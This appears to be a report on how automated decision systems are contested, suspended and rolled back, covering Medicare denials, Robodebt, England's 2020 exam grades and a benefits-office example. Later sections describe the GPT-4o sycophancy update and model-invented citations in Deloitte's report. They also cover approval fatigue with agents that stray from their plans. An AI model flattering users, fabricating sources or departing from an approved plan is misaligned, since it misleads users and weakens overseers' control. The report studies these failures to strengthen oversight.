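Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that they denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023, or 6.4% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly overturned 81.7% of those they reviewed on appeal.

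These figures cover all denials, whether or not software recommended them, and nobody can separate the two groups using the published data. A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns a specific algorithm, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and they describe 90% as the tool's error rate. UnitedHealth has said that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. Australia's aged-care figures, described earlier, do concern results that software determined.

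| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that changed the decision | Do the figures concern an algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | Some may, but the data do not show which |
| UnitedHealth lawsuit | About 0.2% of policyholders | More than 90% | Yes, according to the plaintiffs |
| Australian aged-care funding | Unknown | About 59% of those decided | Yes, a tool with fixed rules |

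Even if the plaintiffs' 90% is right, it is the share of appeals that succeed, not the tool's error rate, and people who appeal tend to have stronger cases than people who don't. These invented figures show how misleading the success rate can be. Two offices each refuse 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and their reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Office with clear letters | Office with vague letters |
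|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 40 | 4 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 10 | 1 |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 60 | 96 |

In both offices 80% of appeals succeed, although only 10% of refusals were wrong. The error rate for *all* outputs differs from both figures because it includes approvals, and hardly anyone appeals when they receive money they should not have. The second office has a tenth as many complaints as the first and would look better in an annual report, but it leaves far more people without money they should receive.

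A low success rate isn't reassuring either. If reviewers in the first office deferred to the software and rejected half of the good appeals, the success rate would fall to 40%, but the number of uncorrected mistakes would rise from 60 to 80.

The same problem makes the Medicare figures hard to interpret. If every appeal was decided correctly, appeals corrected about 9.6% of all denials (11.7% × 81.7%). Nobody appealed the other 88.3%, so appeal statistics alone can't show where the total share of wrong denials falls between 9.6%, if all the unappealed denials were right, and 98%, if they were all wrong.

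A random sample of denials can show how often requests are wrongly refused. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on a sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019, and found that 13% were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the success rate on appeal, but the two figures cover different years. Some appeals also succeed only because a doctor sends a missing record, so the original denial may have been reasonable on the papers available. Even so, if 13% of 3.2 million denials were for requests that met the rules, that would be more than 400,000.

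Appeals are more useful as a warning of faults than as a measure of the error rate. The ICO advises organisations to monitor them because, if decisions are often changed on review, the system may be faulty. To find the error rate, an office has to re-examine refusals that nobody challenged. It should also record why each appeal succeeded, since knowing that ten succeeded over back pay is much more useful to the system owner than knowing only a rate.

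### People who act for others

An adviser or relative can write for the applicant with his permission. Under the GDPR, he can also authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to the regulator or go to court on his behalf. EU countries may let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation, which helps when the people affected don't know that software harmed them. The UK has not adopted that option for data protection claims.

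Unions can compare cases that look like isolated mistakes to the people involved. The Uber drivers who won in Amsterdam had support from their union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives gig workers the right to have a platform review certain automated decisions, and their representatives can request the review for them where national law allows. The platform must reply within two weeks. Member states must put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Under the AI Act, employers will have to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

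Professional bodies can challenge a method that no single applicant could assess. In 2020 the Royal Statistical Society offered two experts to Ofqual, which was preparing its grading algorithm. The society withdrew because it believed the required confidentiality agreement would stop the experts from speaking publicly. Confidential advice may improve a tool, but it doesn't help the people affected contest the result.

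An ombudsman can investigate a whole scheme after a few complaints, as Australia's ombudsman did with aged care, but usually can't force anyone to act. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated 232 families unfairly when it stopped their childcare benefits, and recommended compensation. The government resigned over the wider scandal more than three years later.

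Organisations can also consult the people affected before deploying a tool. When an organisation must assess the risks of its data processing, the GDPR requires it to seek the views of those affected or their representatives "where appropriate", which leaves it considerable freedom not to. A welfare adviser, for example, might point out in the first meeting that payslips can include back pay, because she sees such payslips every week. Consultation works best when the organisation has to publish what people said and how it responded.

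### The burden on those least able to appeal

Individual appeals put most of the work on the person the software has harmed. They have to understand a letter, find documents, meet deadlines and argue with an office they depend on for money. Few people would persist as long as CK did over a €10 phone contract. She had a lawyer and, from October 2019, a final ruling in her favour, but the company gave her no further information. She was still trying to enforce that ruling when the EU court answered the Vienna court's questions in February 2025.

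A complaint to the regulator may not help either. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened it with legal action.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes a related philosophical argument. Researchers who study recourse usually ask how a person can get a better result from a system, such as admission or credit, but someone else has already decided which results are available and what counts as merit or need. Ji adds that disadvantaged people have fewer trusted guides, know less about how institutions work and suffer more when a system misdirects them. The paper is about major life choices and contains no data on appeals, but these disadvantages are plausible reasons why people with good cases don't appeal.

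An organisation need not wait for an appeal to review a decision. British benefit law generally allows an office to revise a decision at any time if the office's own error caused the mistake. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own denial of care must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't have to appeal twice. A benefits office could also have a second person decide every refusal that depends on a sudden jump in income, whether or not anyone complains. If an appeal exposes a fault, the office can search for everyone else the fault affected.

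An office can reopen cases without being asked only if its records show that something may be wrong. Software can find everyone whose recorded wages rose sharply in March, but it may not be able to tell back pay from a permanent rise. The office can at least write to them and ask which it was before it refuses them.

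## How is a faulty system stopped and its past decisions undone?

Suppose the back-pay fault began in March, when the benefits office installed version 3.2 of its software, which counted one-off payments as salary. Three weeks later the system owner notices the fault and reinstalls version 3.1 in an afternoon. The next claimant with back pay gets a correct recommendation. But the man who earns £900 a month still has no housing support, and he may have borrowed money or fallen behind with his rent since the office refused him.

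Reinstalling version 3.1 rolled back the software but did not reverse its past decisions. Restoring people to their earlier position usually takes more work, and how much depends mostly on the records the office kept before it knew of any fault.

### The work that 21 days of errors can cause

The faulty version ran for 21 days, and the office made 400 decisions a day, or 8,400 in all. A quarter of them, 2,100, refused or reduced a payment. A caseworker needs about half an hour to decide one of these claims again from the original documents, so can do 12 a day.

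| What the office's records show | Decisions to reopen | Working days for one caseworker | Working days for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version scored each claim, and the outcome | 2,100 | 175 | 35 |
| Which version scored each claim, but not the outcome | 8,400 | 700 | 140 |
| The outcomes, but only that the fault began in the last 90 days | 9,000 | 750 | 150 |

Not knowing when the fault began costs slightly more here than not knowing the outcomes.

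Even the first row may be too optimistic, because it leaves out the 6,300 claims that the office approved. Some of those claimants may receive too little, like the one with the mistyped rent. The office could reopen a random 300 of these approvals, which would take one caseworker another 25 days. If none of the 300 is wrong, the error rate among all the approvals is probably below about 1%.

An office that also kept the data behind each recommendation can rerun the 2,100 adverse claims through the corrected system once the provider has fixed the fault, and begin by reviewing those whose result changes. If 240 change, one caseworker can decide them again in 20 days. Rerunning the claims finds only errors caused by the fault that the provider fixed, so someone should still check a sample of the rest.

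### What to have ready before launch

Without a plan for suspending the software, managers will argue about who may stop it while it continues to process claims. The office should therefore agree in advance when to investigate the software and when to suspend it. The limits below are examples, and each office has to set its own.

| What happens | What the system owner does |
|---|---|
| Six overrides in a week have the same reason code | Investigates, and leaves the software on |
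| The share of claims with a red label doubles and nobody can explain why | Suspends the label until someone has checked a sample by hand |
| An audit finds more wrong refusals than management's limit allows | Suspends recommendations to refuse |
| A court or tribunal rejects the method | Suspends the method for everyone until a lawyer confirms in writing that it is lawful |
| A credible report links the software to serious harm | Holds all similar decisions the same day |
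| The software stops recording its version or outputs | Suspends it, because nobody could trace its decisions later |

One named person, with a deputy for holidays, should be able to suspend the system without asking anybody. Senior management may have the final say over a service that thousands of households depend on, but it can decide after that person has stopped the system. If they have to wait for a meeting first, a system that makes 400 decisions a day will keep making them until then.

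An office that withdraws a faulty version of its software needs an earlier version that still works. If the income limit went up in April, the earlier version may still apply last year's limit and wrongly refuse people whose income is within the new one. The office should therefore test the earlier version on current claims after every update. Its contract should require the provider to keep that version available and restore it within a stated number of hours. If every version has the same fault, the office has to work without the software.

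Deciding claims without the software takes more staff than many organisations still have. Suppose an office has eight caseworkers who each decide 50 claims a day with the software and 30 without it. When the system owner switches it off, the caseworkers can decide 240 of the day's 400 claims, and after ten working days 1,600 people are waiting. The office would need 14 caseworkers to keep up, and more to reopen old decisions at the same time. It can borrow trained staff from other teams, or prioritise claims from people whose rent is due. It should occasionally work without the software to measure how many claims staff can actually decide per day, because they may have lost speed or skill since they last did so.

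The log has to link each decision to the exact version of the system behind it. "Version" should cover the rules, settings and instructions as well as the software, since a change to any of them can alter the output. Staff also need to be able to retrieve the records. Toye Scott, Stiles and Debata (2022), in *Managing New Technology*, describe a hospital that abandoned an AI project because the data it required were spread across twenty older systems. An office that keeps scores, decisions and payments in separate systems could have the same trouble finding the people a fault affected. It can test this by picking a past week and asking for a list of everyone it refused on a particular version's recommendation.

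The office should write to these people before it has finished reviewing their cases:

> Between 3 and 23 March our software treated some one-off payments as monthly salary. This may be why we refused you housing support. We are looking at your claim again and you do not need to reapply. If you have fallen behind with your rent since our decision, please phone us today.

This letter saves people from having to appeal and lets the office ask about damage that its own files don't show. It will worry some people whose refusal was correct, so the office shouldn't promise them money.

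### What current rules require

The most direct duty to stop a faulty system is in Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission sets it out. A deployer must suspend a high-risk system if there is "reason to consider" that it could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The threshold for suspension is fairly low, because the deployer doesn't need proof. But the duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it leaves open who in the organisation may suspend the system.

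In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office (OMB) requires federal agencies to "safely discontinue use" of any high-impact AI function that does not comply with the memorandum's minimum practices. This duty does not apply to a tool that meets every requirement on paper but still produces wrong results. The agency must instead monitor such a tool, including for changes after launch, and take "appropriate mitigations". It must also provide a fail-safe where practicable.

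The memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It would therefore probably not cover a tool like Robodebt, which used a fixed formula to spread annual income evenly over the year.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards institute, recommends that organisations document who is responsible for managing risks, plan for failures in high-risk systems bought from others, and have a procedure for taking systems out of use safely. It also recommends showing that a system can fail safely and measuring response times when it fails. NIST is revising the framework. The changes the White House requested in July 2025 concern misinformation, diversity and climate change, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), so they give no obvious reason to drop these provisions.

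None of these texts expressly requires an organisation to find everyone affected by a fault and reopen their cases. M-25-21 requires agencies to offer a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate, but the affected person has to take the first step. The AI Act sets a minimum of only six months for keeping logs, so someone who discovers a fault after a year may find that the deployer has lawfully deleted the logs needed to trace it. Unless data protection law prevents it, an office should keep the logs for as long as anyone can still challenge the decisions.

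### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for more than four years, although government lawyers had doubted its central method before it started. Beach (2026), the judge who approved its latest settlement, explains the method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed, the person had to explain the difference sufficiently or owe the government a debt.

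Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and received benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry wrote in The Conversation that the method assumed many people on benefits had stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students.

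Before pilots in 2015 and an online platform in September 2016, a mismatch in tax records led staff to review the file manually, according to the inquiry's account quoted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). LSJ, an Australian legal journal, reports that the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016. Recipients now had to find the error themselves, and some would have needed payslips from jobs they had left years before.

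Lawyers at the social services department first warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with benefit law, which was based on what people actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for cabinet did not mention legal risk or averaging, and it falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly from this one.

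Later warnings came from outside the department, when the administrative tribunal refused in numerous cases to accept averaging as the basis for a debt. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the government kept using the method against everyone else. Beach considers that the scheme's unlawfulness was certainly clear by 2017, two and a half years before the government stopped it in November 2019.

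In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese blames the delay on a government that dismissed warnings from public servants, victims and lawyers. He had a political reason to say so because he became prime minister by defeating that government, but the judge's chronology supports his main point.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It took money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Undoing this has gone in stages:

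- In 2020 the government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, and the prime minister apologised, according to the Australian financial regulator APRA (2024).
- In June 2021 a court approved a settlement of about A$112 million on top of the refunds.
- A Royal Commission, the public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It brought out thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled.
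- Those documents supported a new claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it. A second settlement followed in 2025, and Beach approved it in June 2026.

Under the second settlement, the government pays up to A$475 million in compensation and up to A$60 million to distribute it. People it recovered money from can receive A$1,750 without proving any loss. They can also ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a larger payment, including up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the expected dates as October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed ones, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

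Only people who registered by May 2026 can receive anything from this settlement. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 did, fewer than a third of those against whom the government had raised debts. Some of the others may have suffered little further loss, but some had probably moved, missed the notice or wanted nothing more to do with the agency. A fixed payment to everyone on the government's list would have reached more of them, but it would also have paid some who had lost nothing.

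Money cannot undo all of the harm. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would have directed the warnings to people who could act on them. It recommends that managers review and answer feedback from frontline staff, and that the agency bring tribunal cases raising significant legal issues to the attention of senior officials. It also recommends that government departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they did not. Three months is much too long when a system is already making decisions, but a benefits office could apply the same rule with a limit of a few days. The inquiry also recommends that staff generally stop recovering a debt while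 someone is disputing it. An office can pause recovery as soon as it suspects a fault, before it knows which decisions were wrong.

### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, reversed its algorithm's results within four days. The government had cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic. Schools sent Ofqual the grade they thought each student would have achieved and a ranking of their students in each subject. The algorithm set each school's grades largely according to its results in earlier years and assigned them in order of rank. A student at a school that had rarely produced top grades could therefore be denied one, however good her own work was.

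Students received their A-level results, which decide most university places, on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered some 280,000 grades, about 39% of those that schools had proposed. After protests, Ofqual and the government announced on 17 August that every student would receive the higher of the school's grade and the algorithm's. They applied the same rule to GCSEs, the exams for 16-year-olds, before those results came out on 20 August.

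They could act so fast because a complete set of alternative grades already existed. Ofqual could replace one recorded grade with another without reopening 280,000 cases or waiting for students to appeal. The fault was also unusually visible because everyone received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Robodebt letters, by contrast, went to people individually, and a recipient might easily have thought the mistake was hers.

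The substitute grades were also flawed. Schools had graded more generously than examiners usually do, and some more generously than others, so the share of top grades rose sharply. Ofqual's algorithm had been meant to prevent this. But after results day, the choice was between accepting the generous grades and waiting for more accurate ones that would arrive too late for the start of university.

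Even a four-day delay caused harm that corrected grades could not undo. Universities had begun giving places to other applicants on 13 August. The government lifted its limit on student numbers, but some courses were full, and some students who now had the grades they needed had to wait a year. Toye Scott and colleagues count the algorithm among the high-profile failures that have raised concern about how organisations govern new technology. Scotland had abandoned a similar method two days before England published its results, so Ofqual and ministers had at least one clear chance to stop before anyone in England received a grade.

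### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 is a useful example of how to restore an earlier version because the company published an account of each step, although it does not take official decisions about the chatbot's users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began releasing the update to its GPT-4o model on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

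OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked good alone combined to cause this. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's own testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, a small group of users liked the new version, and no test measured flattery. The company chose to trust the figures over the testers' impressions. It now calls this the wrong decision.

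After the release, staff watched how people used the model and what they said about it. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread public complaints. By Sunday OpenAI was sure something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm while the company prepared to restore the previous version. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a post from Tuesday in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow.

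A benefits office could follow the same order. If restoring version 3.1 will take a day, the system owner can first switch off the red label, or tell caseworkers to calculate by hand every claim that includes back pay. He should record the time of each change, because claims decided on Monday morning will have gone through a different system from those decided on Friday.

OpenAI restored the software within days, but this could not help anyone who had already quarrelled with family or stopped a treatment on the model's encouragement. OpenAI's account describes changes to its tests and release process but mentions no attempt to reach people who might have acted on the answers. It is hard to see how the company could have found them all among some 500 million users, with no record of what they did next.

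OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. The equivalent for other organisations would be to at least review an update when a few experienced caseworkers are uneasy about it, even if the dashboard shows no problem.

### Why one took days and another took years

| | Robodebt | Exam grades | GPT-4o update |
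|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Legal advice in late 2014, before launch | Scotland's reversal two days before results | Testers' doubts before release |
| Time from launch to stopping | More than four years | Four days | About five days |
| Who could stop it | Ministers and senior officials, or a court | Ofqual and ministers | OpenAI |
| What replaced the faulty results | Nothing ready; debts later set to zero | Schools' own grades | The previous version |
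| What nobody could undo | Deaths, illness and years of distress | Some lost university places | What people did after bad advice |

In all three cases someone had reason to worry before the system affected the public. Better monitoring might have helped OpenAI, but it would have done little about Robodebt, where officials had the essential information in writing. The people who doubted Robodebt lacked the power to stop it, which lay with people who had promised savings from it. OpenAI and the British government also had reasons to defend their systems, but both faced loud complaints from many people at once and had something to replace the faulty results.

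The power to suspend a system is therefore safest with someone whose budget and reputation don't depend on keeping it on. A small office may have no such person. In that case, the system owner should have to send the compliance officer written reasons whenever they decide not to suspend the system after a trigger. If senior management wants to ignore the fault, only an outside body is likely to help. The inquiry into Robodebt recommended that Australia consider giving such a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

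### The costs of stopping too readily

A rule of "if in doubt, switch it off" would also harm people. In the example above, each day without the software adds 160 people to those waiting for a decision. Caseworkers who hurry to keep up will make mistakes, and they may be less accurate than the software was. If the alarm turns out to be false, the office will have caused these delays and mistakes without any benefit.

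The system owner has to compare these costs while he is still unsure whether there is a fault. Let p be the chance that the fault is real, H the harm that the software would do in a day if it is, and S the harm done by a day's suspension. He should suspend if

p × H > S

Suppose a real fault would cause 40 wrong refusals a day, and management counts one wrong refusal as equal to 20 delayed decisions. H is then 800 and S is 160, so he should suspend the software once he thinks the fault is more than 20% likely to be real. The calculation is crude, because it ignores mistakes in the manual work and nobody knows p exactly. But it shows why waiting for proof is usually a mistake when the software may be doing serious harm. If a wrong refusal can lead to an eviction that the office could not reverse, H is larger and he should act on weaker evidence.

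Frequent false alarms may also lead managers to take the power away from him. In the earlier example, ten reason codes with a trigger of six overrides a week produced about nine false alarms a year. An office that suspended its software for two days each time would be without it for 18 days a year. The first trigger in the table above therefore leads only to an investigation.

Suspending a single function is often enough. The office could turn off only the recommendations to refuse, which would leave about 100 claims a day to decide entirely by hand. Four caseworkers could do that at 30 claims each, but the other four, using the software, could handle only 200 of the remaining 300. The queue would grow by 100 a day instead of 160, and by less if the first four helped after finishing their own claims. But the office should do this only if it has reason to think the approvals are sound.

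OMB recognises that stopping or restricting a tool can be dangerous. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if complying with it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid. An agency with no fallback can easily argue that its critical operations depend on the software, so poor preparation makes a waiver easier to justify. An office can avoid this by approving a system only after staff have shown that they can work without it.

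Restarting the software should also be harder than stopping it. One person can suspend it on a suspicion, but two should agree before it restarts, and one of them should have no responsibility for delivering its savings. They should first test the corrected version on the claims that exposed the fault, and on a sample of ordinary claims in case the correction has caused a new fault. People still waiting for their old decisions to be reopened should keep their caseworkers when the software restarts.

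## What changes when the tool is a language model or an agent?

Most of the tools described so far produce a score, a label or an amount. Suppose the benefits office also gives its caseworkers an assistant built on a language model, software that writes text in response to a request, or prompt. The assistant reads a claimant's folder, summarises it and drafts the decision letter.

A caseworker can check an income figure against a payslip in a minute. A language model's two-page summary takes more work to check because it might give a wrong date, leave out a landlord's letter or describe back pay as a pay rise, and she has to look for all of these errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that there is often no single correct answer to check long text against. Two good summaries of the same case file can differ in almost every sentence,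 so she can't assume a summary is wrong because it differs from her own.

A longer text is also more likely to contain a mistake and takes longer to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that a summary makes 40 factual statements and each has a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about one summary in three contains a mistake. Checking all 40 statements at 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the 12 minutes the office allowed for a full review in the earlier example, so the summary saves time only if she leaves much of it unchecked.

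Mistakes are harder to spot from the writing itself when the writer is a language model. A hurried colleague's mistakes often come with typos or gaps that make a reader suspicious, but a language model's wrong sentences are usually as well written as its right ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy.

The output also depends on how the caseworker asks. "Summarise this claim" and "Why might this claim be fraudulent?" will produce different accounts of the same folder, and even the same prompt can produce different text on different days. A detection rate the office measured with one prompt may not hold for another. The office should therefore fix the prompts for routine work and log each one with its output. It also has to count errors in the finished letter, because a caseworker who changes three words of a draft has neither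 accepted nor rejected it.

### Agreement and confident wording

A chatbot may change its answer to suit the caseworker's view of a claim, whereas a risk score stays the same. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic models endorsed users more often than people did when judging the same situations. Users still preferred and trusted these models more than less sycophantic ones. A provider that trains its model on users' ratings can unintentionally strengthen the tendency, as OpenAI probably did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

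Suppose the caseworker types, "He earns £1,500, so he isn't eligible, is he?" If the assistant agrees, she has learned little, because her question suggested the answer. But she may feel more certain, as the mistaken teams in the quiz experiment apparently did when an AI agreed with them. Cognitive forcing therefore protects her less if the assistant can read her first judgement. She should record that judgement elsewhere and ask a neutral question, such as "What does each payment on this payslip consist of?"

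A model can also state a guess in the same tone as a fact. It is still uncertain how much more checking people would do if a model expressed doubt or agreed less readily. The experiments on highlighting uncertainty had mixed results, and the finding that users trust agreeable models doesn't show how often they accept those models' mistakes. Providers may have little commercial reason to find out, since the most effective safeguards often frustrate people.

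### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The paper contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning, as when they use a calculator.

Their three experiments used seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10p, but it costs 5p. For each puzzle, participants could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

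The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed about 80% of its wrong answers. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without the chatbot, although about half of its answers were wrong.

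The 80% overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tempts people even without a chatbot. The 14.3-percentage-point fall in accuracy is a better measure. Participants consulted the chatbot on about 53% of the puzzles it got wrong. If it affected accuracy only when consulted, accuracy in those cases fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), which is still a large effect.

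In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate with or without the chatbot. The third experiment, with 450 participants, tested whether people would resist wrong answers if they had a reason to. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

| Share of puzzles solved | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
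|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People given rewards and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% for the others. That supports the earlier argument for making staff accountable for accuracy. But rewards and feedback also made people better at the puzzles without the chatbot. Compared with that higher baseline, wrong advice lowered their performance by about 19 points, against about 12 for people without rewards. The baselines come from one puzzle per person, so this difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. The experiment also can't separate the effect of feedback from that of money, and an office can rarely tell a caseworker immediately whether she was right.

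Shaw and Nave counted how often people followed wrong answers, which doesn't directly measure the state of mind that "surrender" describes. Their count includes anyone who thought hard and found the explanation convincing. The results are therefore good evidence of over-reliance on a chatbot, but weaker evidence that people had stopped thinking. They are consistent with the trial described earlier, in which physicians with training in language models did worse with flawed recommendations than with correct ones.

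### Deloitte's invented references

A citation looks like evidence because the reader could look it up. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people treated the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte completed a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the software that automates welfare penalties. According to the news site Region (2025), the report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

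Deloitte explained in a letter, later released by the Department of Finance (2025), that the client had agreed to let it analyse computer code with a tool based on ChatGPT. At the end of the project, its team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. When a citation lacks a title or page number, a language model asked to complete it can invent a plausible one, even though the task looks clerical.

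Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking outputs against the sources. According to the letter, staff reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the client because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". These two statements don't show how thorough the review was. But nobody can tell from a well-formatted reference whether its source exists, so even a careful reviewer would have missed the invented references if she only read the list.

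The client apparently missed the errors too, since it published the report in August. A welfare academic noticed them and contacted a journalist, according to a media enquiry released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations.

The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, then published a corrected version in October, with a note that the changes did not affect the findings. The department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), lists further corrections in February 2026. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the finance department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers.

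The Department of Finance now has contract templates that let agencies refuse or permit a consultant's use of AI. If an agency permits it, the consultant may use only approved systems, must check their outputs and must keep detailed records of their use. The records may help most, because the client can use them to see which parts to examine. A general duty to check adds less, since Deloitte's own policies already required checks.

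When an office drafts documents with AI, software can check whether each reference exists. A person can then open the sources cited for the most important claims and see whether they support those claims.

### Approval fatigue

An agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. It might ask a claimant's employer for a missing payslip, change the income on file and send the decision letter. A common safeguard is to make the agent request permission before each step.

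If an agent makes 100 approval requests an hour, the caseworker has 36 seconds for each if she does nothing else. If ten of them need three minutes each, the other 90 get 20 seconds each. People then tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

Anthropic, which sells the programming agent Claude Code, has published some of the few figures on how people respond to an agent's requests for approval. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of them. Like any agreement rate, this doesn't show how well people check the requests. Anthropic notes that most are probably for safe, routine commands.

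A more informative test used dangerous commands. Hyrax, which describes Anthropic's results, reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to justify letting the classifier approve most steps. A fair comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that the testers and the classifier each blocked.

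Many users don't look at individual steps. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study found that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber puts the figure for experienced users at more than 40%. Some experienced users may have become careless, and others may have learned which tasks the agent can safely do unsupervised.

People seem to pay more attention to whole plans. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, although some of those users will have changed their minds rather than found a mistake in the plan. The caseworker can judge a plan such as "Correct the March income, recalculate the payment and draft a letter" more easily than 30 separate requests to open or save a file. She still has to check the result, because an agent doesn't always follow its plan.

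### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that approval fatigue is only part of the problem, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person who used to do the work now approves what the agent does, so she loses skill, as Bainbridge described. The agent also produces plans, messages and intermediate results faster than she can read them.

Language models and agents can add a feedback loop. If a provider treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, including those from tired caseworkers, the training will reinforce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later versions would then be easier to approve without thinking, even though nobody intended this.

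The Polish colonoscopy study gives some support to the claim about lost skill, but the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper includes no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence about agents comes from programmers, including their accounts of their own lapses.

They propose six groups of measures. Several resemble ones described earlier, such as seeded errors and regular work without the tool.

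| Group | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Before a refusal, the screen asks the caseworker what evidence would change her mind |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a related set of changes and shows them together |
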